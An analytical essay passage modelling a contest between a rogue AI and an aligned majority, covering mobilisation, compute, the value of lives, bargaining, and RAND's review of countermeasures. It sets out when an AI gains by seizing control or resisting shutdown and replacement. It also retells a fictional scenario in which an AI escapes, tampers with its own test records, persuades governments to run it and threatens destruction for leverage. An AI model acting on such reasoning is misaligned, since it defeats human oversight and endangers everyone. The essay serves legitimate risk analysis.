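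Even so, the wartime record is hard to reconcile with a floor near 90%. The Soviet Union's income per head before the war was about a third of America's, and well below today's world average, yet it diverted a larger share of its output to the war than America did. The economies of poor countries under heavy attack have more often collapsed. China's did after Japan attacked in 1937, as Russia's had in the First World War. When industry turned to war production, it had less to sell to farmers, who then sent less food to the towns. The Soviet government avoided this largely by controlling the food supply so tightly that farmers could not withhold food.

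The floor therefore depends partly on administration as well as on the food supply. Britain imported much of its food and fuel, but it had the transport and civil service to ration what arrived. German occupiers took 30–40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but a much smaller share from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe, where people had less to spare and output was harder to collect.

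Moving from America's 42% to Japan's 76% would lower the rogue AI's chance by about one percentage point, compared with 26 points for moving from today's 2.5% to Ukraine's 40%. Against a rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources, whether the majority mobilises at all matters far more than exactly how much it has to keep back.

### How quickly an economy can switch

Mobilisation takes time. Between 1940 and 1942 the Soviet Union moved 44% of its output from civilian to military uses. The largest two-year shifts were 38% in Britain, 31% or 32% in the United States and 15% in Italy, where the loss of imports held back war production.

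Suppose the majority starts at today's 2.5% and raises its spending at the American pace, about 16 percentage points a year. If the contest were decided after three months, the majority would be spending 6.4 units and the rogue AI would have a 13% chance of winning. After a year the chance would be 5%, and after two years just under 3%. These figures are based on a steady pace, but real mobilisations tend to start slowly.

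During those two years, the limit on the majority's resources has little to do with welfare. The majority has goods to spare, but they are in the wrong form. A rogue AI that could finish the struggle in a few weeks would face little more than the majority's peacetime defences, and an outside observer could not distinguish this from a welfare floor of more than 95%.

### Computing power

A struggle with a rogue AI might depend more on computing than on tanks, and AI developers already use much of their computing for work that nobody's welfare immediately depends on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training new models. Research took a larger share in 2024, when, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1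 billion on research and $1.8 billion (about 31% of the total) on running models for users.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 are similar. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Less than a third of the 2026 amount went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

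Suppose computing were the only resource that mattered, the rogue AI had 1% of it, and the majority refused to cut off any users. If serving users took a third of the majority's machines, the floor would be 33% and the rogue AI would have a 1.5% chance against the remaining machines. If serving users took half, the chance would be 2%.

Treating every user as essential is too cautious in one way, because many of OpenAI's roughly one billion users could manage without a chatbot for a month. But some customers are banks and software companies that use the models to find and fix security holes. Cutting them off would take machines away from the defence, so some of the computing that looks like consumption already contributes to the defence.

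The research half could probably switch to defense quickly. Training and running AI models use broadly similar hardware, so a developer that paused a training run could have many of the same chips running defensive AI agents within days. The delay would more likely come from deciding what the agents should do and checking that they were trustworthy, which would be harder if the rogue AI came from the same developer.

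The serving half would be slower to move. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to their models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not have operational control over the machines behind those sales, in which case it cannot move them to research. It would then need the cloud company's agreement or a government order to move them to defence.

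A developer that stopped serving customers would also lose the income that pays for its rented machines. Anthropic, for example, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice what it spent on computing. A developer could survive a few weeks without customer income, but it would need public funding for a long contest.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, and that OpenAI alone used 10–15% at the end of 2025. The rest is spread across many other companies and uses. Most of it could in principle help the majority, but redirecting it would take many separate decisions, and a rogue AI would have started acting before any of them were made.

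### A richer world with the same appetites

A floor of food and shelter shrinks as a share of output when the economy grows. If output became ten times larger and the population stayed the same, basic needs would still cost about $9 trillion, but that would be 0.5% of output instead of 5%.

Economic growth would make almost no difference to the rogue AI's chance if the floor is already as low as 5%, but it would matter more if the floor is high. If the AI's share of resources stayed at 1%, tenfold growth would turn a 50% floor into a 5% floor and cut the AI's chance against an all-out majority from 2.0% to 1.05%. A 90% floor would become a 9% floor, and the chance would drop from 9.2% to 1.1%. On this view, having to provide for people is mostly a temporary handicap, and AI itself may remove it by making the world richer.

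The objection is that people's idea of what they need grows too. The World Bank's first international poverty line, in 1990, was $1 a day. When the Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3.00 in 2025, the number of people it counted as extremely poor went up by 125 million, though nobody had become poorer. Inflation explains part of the change, but the line rose substantially even after adjusting for it (Our World in Data, 2025).

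The World Bank bases its poverty lines on national ones, using 1,747 lines from 163 countries in the latest update. Richer countries set higher lines. The Bank now also tracks poverty against a line typical of upper-middle-income countries, which is $8.30 after the update, nearly three times the basic line. If the floor tripled while output grew tenfold, a floor that started at 5% of output would fall to 1.5%, and one that started at 50% would fall to 15%. If the floor grew as fast as output, its share of output would stay the same.

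The public spending that voters demand may grow faster than poverty lines. Voters in rich countries expect pensions and medical treatment that hardly anyone had a century ago, and they punish governments that take them away. If AI put many people out of work, they would depend on public payments for most of their income, and they would probably expect those payments to rise with the economy. A government might then be able to divert only a small part of an enormous output to the contest.

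I think this objection is right about peacetime but doesn't establish a floor in the strict sense. If voters would never let governments take more than they do now, c would be 97.5% and the rogue AI would have a 29% chance of winning. Yet Ukrainians accepted a more than tenfold rise in the military's share of output once Russia had invaded, and the British accepted years of rationing. People claim less output for themselves when they can see the danger. These claims behave like a high opportunity cost, which a majority will accept if it values victory enough. They would help a rogue AI most while people were still unsure whether there was anything to fight.

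Dependence on AI could raise the minimum that the majority must keep back for human welfare, and fear would not lower it again. Today people could give up most of their chatbots and still eat. But if hospitals, farms and delivery networks come to run on AI systems and nobody keeps the older methods working, some of the computing that the majority could now spare will become as hard to divert as food.

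## Does the rogue AI have more at stake than the majority?

If losing meant extinction, people would have far more at stake than the 100 units, or one year's world output, used in many of the earlier examples. A rogue AI might therefore not have the stronger will to win, though people often assume it would because it has a single aim and would give up anything for it.

### The price of everyone's life

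Governments put a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the same figure for 2025.

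Most people are much poorer than Americans, so they can pay less for safety. StatisticsTimes' *GDP per capita of United States* (2026) and *World GDP per capita* (2025) put output per person in 2025 at about $89,600 in the United States and $14,550 worldwide. Scaling the American figure in proportion gives about $2.3 million for the average person. For 8.2 billion people, the total is about $19 quadrillion, or 160 times the $118 trillion of world output in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

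In the running example, this makes the majority's stake about 160 years of output (16,000 units), well above the 100 years (10,000 units) at which it would commit everything. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gets a similar ratio by valuing a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year.

Neither figure counts future generations. In Jones's model, adding one future generation as large as the present one triples the stake. That would make no difference here, because the majority is already spending all it has.

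### Problems with the estimate

The size of the majority's stake depends on how the value of a life changes with income. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found that a 1% rise in income goes with a 0.94% to 1.05% rise in the value of a life on average, which supports scaling that value in proportion to income. After they controlled for other factors, the range fell to 0.65% to 0.80%. These lower rates would raise the majority's stake to between 230 and 300 years of output. A rate above about 1.25% would bring it below 100 years.

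Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, warn against applying American rates to much poorer countries. US agencies typically assume that, as incomes grow over time, the value per statistical life rises 0.4% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. At 0.5%, the value for someone who earns $1,000 a year would be $1.5 million, or 1,500 years' income, which nobody earning that much could pay.

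The method also gives some lives much more weight than others. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, calculated average values per statistical life of $6.4 million in the richest group of countries and $107,000 in the poorest. This sixty-to-one gap may reflect what people can pay, but it doesn't measure how much their lives matter.

A more basic problem is that these values describe small risks. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) points out that a value of $10 million doesn't mean that many people would accept certain death for $10 million. In an all-out contest, people would give up most of what they consume. If the opportunity cost rises in inverse proportion to what is left, a majority with a stake of 16,000 units would stop at about 69 units of effort, and the rogue AI's chance of winning would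 be 1.4% instead of 1%.

Societies may also not value their survival as the sum of their members' lives. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, tests this with American spending on asteroid defence. By Chevalier's rough estimate, $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, nearly nine times the output per person in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States* (2025). The true value per life could be higher, since the first successful test may have reduced the risk by more than its planners expected.

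Finally, defeat might not mean extinction. The table includes a case in which one defeat in ten kills everyone and the other nine do comparatively little harm.

| Basis for the majority's stake | V_M | Majority's effort | Rogue AI's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's output | 100 | 9 | 10% |
| Everyone's life, at the value implied by asteroid spending | 900 | 29 | 3.3% |
| A 10% chance that defeat kills everyone, at the official value | 1,600 | 39 | 2.5% |
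| Certain extinction, at the official value | 16,000 | 99 | 1% |

Even the asteroid figure would justify spending more than ten times the share of output that now goes to the world's armed forces. The estimate is too rough to show that the majority would commit everything, but it is hard to reconcile with a stake of only a few units.

### Why people might act as if they had little to lose

People may not believe that the rogue AI exists. If they think there is a probability q that the threat is real, they will multiply their stake by q, and their best effort becomes

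√(q · V_M · r) − r

If the stake is 16,000 units and q is 1%, the majority would spend 11.6 units, and a real rogue AI would have a 7.9% chance of winning. If q were 0.1%, the majority would spend only 3 units, close to today's military spending, and the rogue AI's chance of winning would rise to 25%.

Jones's results show how much such beliefs matter. In 10 million simulations, with extinction risks between 0% and 2%, the best level of spending on prevention averaged 8.1% of output a year. But it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or money did too little to reduce it.

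A failed takeover attempt might not persuade people to shut AI systems down. One commenter in the forum discussion *Risk averse AIs* predicts that people would call it an isolated mistake by one company, or object that a shutdown would cost too much. The AI might also make the attempt look ambiguous, and people outside the laboratory might never learn of it. Chevalier doubts that the public could judge whether governments were spending enough when the probability of disaster is so uncertain.

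The first losses may also look too small to fight over. Suppose the rogue AI tries to take 4 units of the world's output at a time, and the majority considers only those 4 units. The majority would then only match the rogue AI's single unit, and the rogue AI would win half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

Defence costs money now, and the people who pay for it know they are paying. A company that has to switch off its data centre loses customers that week, while nobody can identify the people the shutdown saved. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of output when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. But as Chevalier observes, those who stayed at home protected themselves first, and governments could keep vaccines for their own citizens. Spending to prevent extinction, by contrast, protects everyone, including those who contribute nothing.

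This free riding weakens the majority more when it has more members. If ten equal blocs each counted only their own tenth of the 16,000 units, they would put in a total of 39 units of effort, and the rogue AI would have a 2.5% chance of winning. With 200 equal countries, total effort would fall to 7.9 units and the AI's chance would rise to 11%. So a few large powers might defend themselves fairly well even if each acted selfishly.

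Rivalry inside the majority could make matters worse. In Polborn's model, each competitor chooses how tightly to restrain a dangerous technology. Looser limits make a competitor stronger but raise the risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone. Suppose two competitors each fear catastrophe a hundred times as much as they value beating the other, and decisiveness is 1. Each would still accept an extra 1-in-40,000 risk of catastrophe to become 1% stronger, and these risks add up. If the contest is decisive enough, both abandon all restraint. Polborn finds that the danger is generally greatest with two competitors, because a small gain in strength is less likely to change who wins when there are more.

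### What the rogue AI stands to lose

A rogue AI may face shutdown if it loses, and this gives it a strong reason to hold nothing back. The earlier formulas let each side keep whatever it doesn't spend. If the majority would seize a defeated AI's remaining resources, saving them helps the AI only if it wins. It then commits its whole unit whenever

V_r ≥ r(r + y)/y

where V_r is what victory is worth on top of any resources it has left. Against a majority that spends 99 units, the threshold is 1.01 units. If the AI could keep its savings after a defeat, the threshold would be 101. An AI with quite ordinary aims might therefore fight as hard as a fanatical one if it had no way out. (The same reasoning applies to people facing extinction, but it hardly changes their effort, since a majority that spends nearly everything will probably survive to use its savings.)

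An AI that could avoid the fight might have much less at stake. If it wanted only to finish a calculation or keep a few machines running, 1% of the world's resources would be more than enough, and it might prefer a settlement to a war. If it valued victory at 50 units and could keep its savings after losing, it would put only 0.16 units into a contest against a majority with a stake of 16,000, and it would have a 0.3% chance of winning.

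Its attitude to risk matters as well. A risk-neutral AI values a 10% chance of controlling everything at a tenth of everything. A risk-averse one gets less from each extra dollar the more it has, so it values the gamble at less than that. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AI systems to follow a utility function of the form

1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is wealth in dollars. Such an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

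With this utility function, an AI would pay at most about $10.50 for a 10% chance of everything, however rich it already was. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would pay at most about $105,000. Both sums are negligible for a rogue AI that holds more than a trillion dollars. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that their approach fails with an AI that is almost certain of victory, though an AI with 1% of the world's resources should not be that certain.

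There is only limited evidence of such caution in current models. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 certain tokens and GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which the researchers count as full risk neutrality. Most newer models picked the option with the higher expected value, but Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. These gambles all had even odds, whereas a bid for world control might offer a small chance of an enormous prize. The researchers also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it can act.

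Developers can make models more cautious. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to match a written description of a risk-averse character. The training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models. It also made all four more inclined to choose quick rewards, and a similar change might make a rogue AI give less weight to the distant future.

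But Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that developers can feasibly train this caution only on low-stakes gambles. They have to hope that it carries over to high stakes. A rogue AI already has aims that its developers did not intend, so it would be unwise to assume they succeeded in shaping its attitude to risk.

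### When an AI gains by confronting people

Short-sightedness could also keep an AI from fighting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward in each period it runs. The AI values a reward one period away at γ times the same reward now, where γ, the discount factor, is close to 1 for a far-sighted AI. While people remain in control, they shut the AI down with a fixed probability p in each period. The AI can remove that risk for good by seizing control. The attempt always succeeds but carries a one-time penalty.

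An AI that never confronts people can expect a total reward of 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). One that seizes control at once earns nothing in the first period and γ/(1 − γ) from then on, before subtracting the cost of the conflict. Confrontation therefore pays if it costs less than

γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperation is worth 50.25 and secure control is worth 99, so the AI gains by fighting if it gives up less than 48.75 periods' reward to do so. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the limit falls to about 3.7. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the AI would not fight even if it gave up nothing. If it gives up nothing, it gains by fighting only when γ is above 1/(1 + √p), which is 0.91 when p is 0.01.

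Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will turn to confrontation unless its values or outside controls prevent it. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that takeover always succeeds. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success and failure means shutdown, then in the worked case the attempt is worth at most 9.9, compared with 50.25 for cooperating. The AI would attempt takeover only if its risk of shutdown while cooperating were above about 9% a period. With a 1% chance of success, it would never attempt takeover at this discount factor, because one more period of normal operation is worth more than the attempt.

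A rogue AI has less to lose by fighting once people have found it and are trying to switch it off. If shutdown is nearly certain, even a 10% chance of winning is better than waiting. AIs that are easily satisfied, cautious or short-sighted would start fewer contests, so a rogue AI that did start one would probably be bolder and more far-sighted than most.

It is therefore safer to assume that the rogue AI wants victory badly enough to spend its whole unit. At m = 1, its chance of winning then depends on the stake the majority acts on, not on the AI's own stake. The chance is 25% if the majority behaves as though it had 16 units to lose, and 1% if it acts on the full 16,000.

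## Does having people to protect weaken the aligned side?

Even a majority that acted on its full stake would have to protect people while it fought, and not all of that burden is spending. Diseases kill people but don't harm computers. A clever AI might persuade people to change sides, and human laws forbid some of the most effective ways of fighting. Christiano listed several of these burdens among the ways strategy-stealing could fail, and gave reasons to think a majority might cope with them.

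### Fragile and persuadable people

Having people to protect gives the aligned side a weakness that a rogue AI doesn't share. An engineered virus could kill much of the population without damaging any chips. An AI that loses a data centre can restart from a backup elsewhere, but people who die can't be restored. Even if the majority's AI systems copied everything the rogue AI did, the people they were defending could still die.

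Christiano replies that people could take shelter and still have most of what they want in the short term, such as food, comfort and company. The expense also looks manageable. If sheltering everyone doubled the cost of basic needs from 5% to 10% of output, the rogue AI's chance against an all-out majority would rise only from 1.05% to 1.1%. A bigger worry is that a virus could spread widely before anyone went indoors. Someone would also still have to run the farms and power stations.

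Persuasion is also dangerous because it moves resources from one side to the other. If the rogue AI persuaded the holders of another 3 units to use them on its behalf, its chance of winning at V_M = 100 would double to 20%, even though the majority would raise its effort from 9 units to 16.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario set in 2027, describes this happening on a large scale. The US government shuts down a rogue AI called Agent-4, but copies escape. Agent-4 then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, claiming that its real offence was refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen governments, including those of India and Brazil, start running it on their own computers. In the comments on the original post, Christiano raised a less dramatic version, in which people might hand their resources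 to some unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

The majority's AI systems could argue back, but they could not use all of the rogue AI's methods. The rogue AI only needs people to do what it wants, but an aligned system is supposed to leave them with beliefs they would still accept if they knew how they had been persuaded, which rules out a lot of effective propaganda. People could also protect themselves from persuasion by letting trusted AI systems screen messages from strangers, though they would then depend heavily on whoever controlled the screening.

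### Reckless gambles

A rogue AI that doesn't care who survives can release untested technology or work on a weapon that might kill everyone. If strategy-stealing meant taking the same gambles, the majority could keep up only by endangering the people it wanted to protect. Christiano argues that the majority can stop a reckless minority instead of copying it.

The answer works well against an opponent that has to build something large and visible, but less well against one that can keep trying in secret. If the majority had a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 18% over 20 attempts and 63% over 100. The majority's 99 units would help mostly by letting the majority catch the AI before it had made many attempts.

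The same ability to cause destruction lets a rogue AI make threats. It may never need to release its virus if people believe it would. How much such a threat is worth depends on what the two sides would settle for.

### Deferring to mistaken wishes

Aligned AI systems might also fight badly because they do what people ask. Wei Dai's worry about mistaken short-term wishes applies to more than how people weigh the distant future. People make many kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist pursuing their true goals would avoid, and unaligned AIs will try to exploit those mistakes. For example, people may fail to understand a subtle strategy and so never let their AI systems copy it, which directly undermines strategy-stealing.

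Christiano replied that "short-term preferences" meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to an instruction to start a car company because car companies are profitable. The AI would then choose the methods, so the user's ignorance of business or war would matter much less.

Wei Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano's earlier essays had described AI systems with much narrower tasks, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug without creating new ones. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preference" in a narrow sense when arguing that such systems would be safe and in a broad sense when arguing that they could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were candidates for one step in training. He said the AI that people used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of which resources were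 useful would draw on everything that unaligned AIs knew. The AI that people used would also serve the preferences they would have on reflection, which may differ from what they say when asked.

A commenter called riceissa objected that people change their minds about many things when they reflect, so an AI that follows their reflective preferences will probably leave its present users unhappy. Christiano replied that the real target was a person's "actual preferences", and agreed that no particular process of reflection was certain to find them.

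The disagreement would matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose an aligned AI cut off a city's electricity to run defensive systems, against the residents' wishes, because it predicted they would approve if they understood the danger. It would look to them much like a rogue AI. If they had just discovered one rogue AI, they might well shut down the one trying to save them. An aligned AI would therefore often have to stop and ask, even when it was right.

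### Scruples and law

The AI Futures Project lists freedom from this need for permission among the advantages of misaligned AIs. An AI that defers to people on important decisions acts more slowly, and it will not take some actions because they break laws or violate norms. In the scenario, Agent-4 helps criminal gangs so that governments will want its help in fighting crime. Elara-3, an aligned American AI, would never consider such a plan, or would at least ask its developer first. Developers also train aligned systems to avoid causing harm, which puts those systems at a disadvantage wherever attack is easier than defence.

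This kind of delay makes each of the majority's units less effective in the running example. In the table, both sides value victory at 100 units, except in the last column, where the majority spends everything.

| Worth of each majority unit | Majority's effort | Rogue AI's chance | Rogue AI's chance against all 99 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.0 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Half | 12.1 | 14% | 2.0% |
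| A tenth | 21.6 | 32% | 9.2% |

An AI system that spent half its time waiting for approval would fit the middle row, a modest handicap for a majority with so much to spare. The last row is more worrying. It might describe a fight in which the rogue AI acted within seconds and the aligned side had to hold a meeting before each response.

Some of these delays would shrink in a crisis. Governments already have emergency powers, and in the scenario the US president uses one to move most of a company's computing to a more trustworthy competitor. Officials could also approve classes of defensive action in advance, so an AI system could isolate an infected network without waiting for permission.

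Scruples can also win an aligned AI more resources. The AI Futures Project counts the truth and human support as advantages for an aligned AI. In its fictional scenario, the American government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other, and Agent-4 tampers with its own records and makes Elara-3 look suspicious. The results are ambiguous, but the government decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and shuts it down. Elara-3 gets Agent-4's computing power and eventually surpasses its ability. A fictional scenario can illustrate how scruples might help, but not how often they would. Still, an aligned AI that ignored the law could easily lose the trust of half its supporters, and losing half its units would set it back about as much as making each unit half as effective.

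### Countermeasures that hurt their users

The majority relies on the same networks and power supplies as the rogue AI, so attacking them would hurt the majority's own people. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examined three things the United States might do quickly and alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. It could explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shut down the internet, or release AI programs to fight the rogue one. Vermeer found none of them likely to be reliable, and described the damage they would do to society without estimating it in money.

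A nuclear explosion less than 100 kilometres up would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, the walls of data centres might protect many of the computers inside, while the pulse could wreck the power lines that people depended on. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them. Vermeer argues that such a strike makes sense only if it harms the AI's ability to reach its goals more than people's ability to survive. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, people would have destroyed the equipment they needed to fight it.

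Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it would interrupt banking, traffic control, public safety and military operations. One target would be the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the servers went offline, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But Vermeer notes that the names exist for people's convenience, and that a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

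A more physical approach would be to shut down the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect to one another, along with important groups of undersea cables. This could disrupt most internet traffic, but private cables and satellites would keep some of it moving. It would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

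Vermeer considers the third option relatively more promising, though still very speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up processing power that the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would try to delete it. The restraints that kept a hunter under human control might make it too weak to win, which is the problem of scruples again. But the hunter could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI scavenged for machines, and Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restraints.

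In the contest model, when both sides commit all their resources, destroying the same fraction of each side's resources leaves their odds unchanged. Each of the three options therefore helps only if it destroys a larger fraction of the rogue AI's resources than of the majority's. Suppose a shutdown disabled nine tenths of the rogue AI's machines. If the majority valued victory at 100 units, the shutdown would be worth up to 12.8 units to them, or less than seven weeks of world output. If they feared extinction and valued victory at 16,000 units, it would be worth almost 180 units, provided they had about 40 left to fight with. A long blackout might therefore be reasonable in the second case but absurd in the first.

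If the shutdown missed the rogue AI and halved the value of the majority's own effort, the AI's chance at V_M = 100 would rise from 10% to 14%. So it matters whether people know what they are fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker proved essential to shaping an international response. A government that blamed a rival country could cut the wrong cables and perhaps start a second war.

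### What each side would accept

Because fighting is so destructive, both sides have reason to look for a settlement. In the running example, where the prize is 100 units, both would prefer any deal that gives the rogue AI between 9 and 19 units to fighting.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives a general formula for this range, from a model that political scientists use to explain why most disputes between countries end without war. If the rogue AI would win with probability p, and fighting would destroy a fraction d of the prize, the AI should accept any share above

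p(1 − d)

and the majority should be willing to concede any share below

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

With p and d both at 0.1, these come to 9% and 19%. (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what the majority itself expects from a war.)

A threat of destruction shifts the bargaining range in a direction that depends on when the rogue AI would carry it out. If people expect to die when the AI wins, they have more to lose and will fight harder. If they expect it to kill them when it is losing, victory is worth less to them and they will fight less hard. A rogue AI that wants a good bargain should therefore threaten to destroy the world if it is losing.

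Suppose the rogue AI could destroy some fraction of the prize if it lost, and the majority believed it would. The table gives the results when the prize is worth 100 units to both sides before any destruction.

| Fraction destroyed if the AI loses | Majority's effort | Rogue AI's chance | Units for the AI that both sides prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 10% | 9 to 19 |
| 25% | 7.7 | 12% | 11 to 41 |
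| 50% | 6.1 | 14% | 13 to 63 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 32% | 31 to 95 |

If the two sides settled in the middle of the range, a believable threat to destroy half the prize would raise the rogue AI's share from 14 units to 38 without any loss to the AI.

If shelters and vaccines cut the amount the AI could destroy from half the prize to a quarter, the majority's expected result from fighting would improve by almost 22 units. That would weaken the AI's position in negotiations, so Christiano's shelters could be worth building even if nobody ever used them.

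The majority might also refuse to believe the threat. Once the AI had lost, it would gain nothing by destroying the world, so it would have to convince people in advance that it would do so anyway, perhaps by building a weapon that went off automatically. And giving in to one blackmailer would encourage others. These are both reasons to resist, but a government would find it hard to act on them when being wrong meant losing half of everything.

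### Why they might fight anyway

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose the prize is 100 units and fighting would destroy a tenth of it. If the rogue AI thinks it has a 30% chance of winning, it expects 27 units from fighting and will accept no less. But if the majority puts the AI's chance at 10%, it expects to keep 81 units by fighting and will offer no more than 19. With this much destruction, no deal is possible if the AI rates its chance more than about 11 percentage points higher than the majority does.

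Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AI. There are no earlier wars between them to learn from, and benchmark scores are weak evidence of who would win one. AI systems can behave unpredictably in new surroundings, and their developers don't fully understand how they make plans. The two sides could still reach a deal if they were uncertain in the same way, but they may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some people may also refuse to see an AI as something they could bargain with. A rogue AI in hiding could hardly prove its strength without revealing where that strength lay.

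Either side may also doubt that the other will keep its word, especially if the balance of power is changing. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units in each of two years, and a war in the first year would decide who gets it in both. The rogue AI has a 10% chance of winning now, and fighting would again destroy a tenth of the prize, so fighting at once gives the majority an expected 162 units. If the majority waits and the AI's chance rises to 70%, the AI can demand at least 63 units in the second year, leaving the majority with at most 37. Even if the AI let it have everything in the first year, the majority would end up with only 137 units, so it does better to attack immediately.

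The AI would promise to ask for less later to avoid a war now, which would give it an expected 18 units. But nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. In this example, the majority prefers an early war whenever it expects the AI's chance of winning to rise above about 42%.

Goldstein gives reasons to expect such shifts. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may learn to improve themselves. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because negotiators can adjust to gradual change. Some compromises would also shift the balance. For example, an AI that accepted an off switch would have given up most of its bargaining power.

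These arguments fit best when the AI's side is gaining ground. A rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources might fall behind as the majority's own systems improved. It would then be the one with reason to strike early. But its chance of winning would be so small that it might prefer to settle while it still had something to offer.

Once a war has begun, the two sides may also fail to limit it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore benefits from holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same. Countries at war have found obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the first use of a nuclear weapon. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own, so it is unclear what a matching limit would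 be. Goldstein suggests that giving AI systems some physical territory might help.

### Small contracts instead of a grand peace

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes peace harder. AI systems are property, and a company has good reason to replace one whose goals only partly match the company's with one that matches better. The AI has equally good reason to resist. Each side then does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off.

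An agreement never to attack each other would not solve the problem. Contracts work because the injured party can go to court, but after a successful takeover nobody would be left to bring a case. A promise never to shut AI systems down would have a similar weakness, since people could break it later.

Salib and Goldstein propose many small deals instead. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, an AI might supply a cancer treatment in exchange for computing time. A court could enforce a deal of that size, and each side would gain from it. After enough of these deals, both sides would have more to lose from a war than they could hope to gain.

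In the running example, fighting offers the rogue AI an expected gain of 9 units. If it values each year's income 5% less than the year before's, trade worth 0.45 units a year would be worth as much to it as fighting. That is a lot for an AI that has only 1 unit. If it discounts the future by only 1% a year, 0.09 units a year would be enough. So trade is most likely to pacify a patient AI, provided it expects people to keep trading with it.

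If the proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* worked, an AI could grow rich through honest trade, which would make it more likely to win a later war. One reader of a forum summary of the paper asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The proposal also suits AIs that live openly under the law better than one that has escaped and gone into hiding, which might not trust a court to hear its case.

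### A treaty with two rogue AIs

The AI Futures Project's scenario ends in a much larger bargain. Agent-4 has allied with Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese AI with great influence over its country's military. By late 2027 they have access to conventional and biological weapons, but they estimate their chance of taking over at 10%. Elara-3 will pull further ahead if they wait, so they offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

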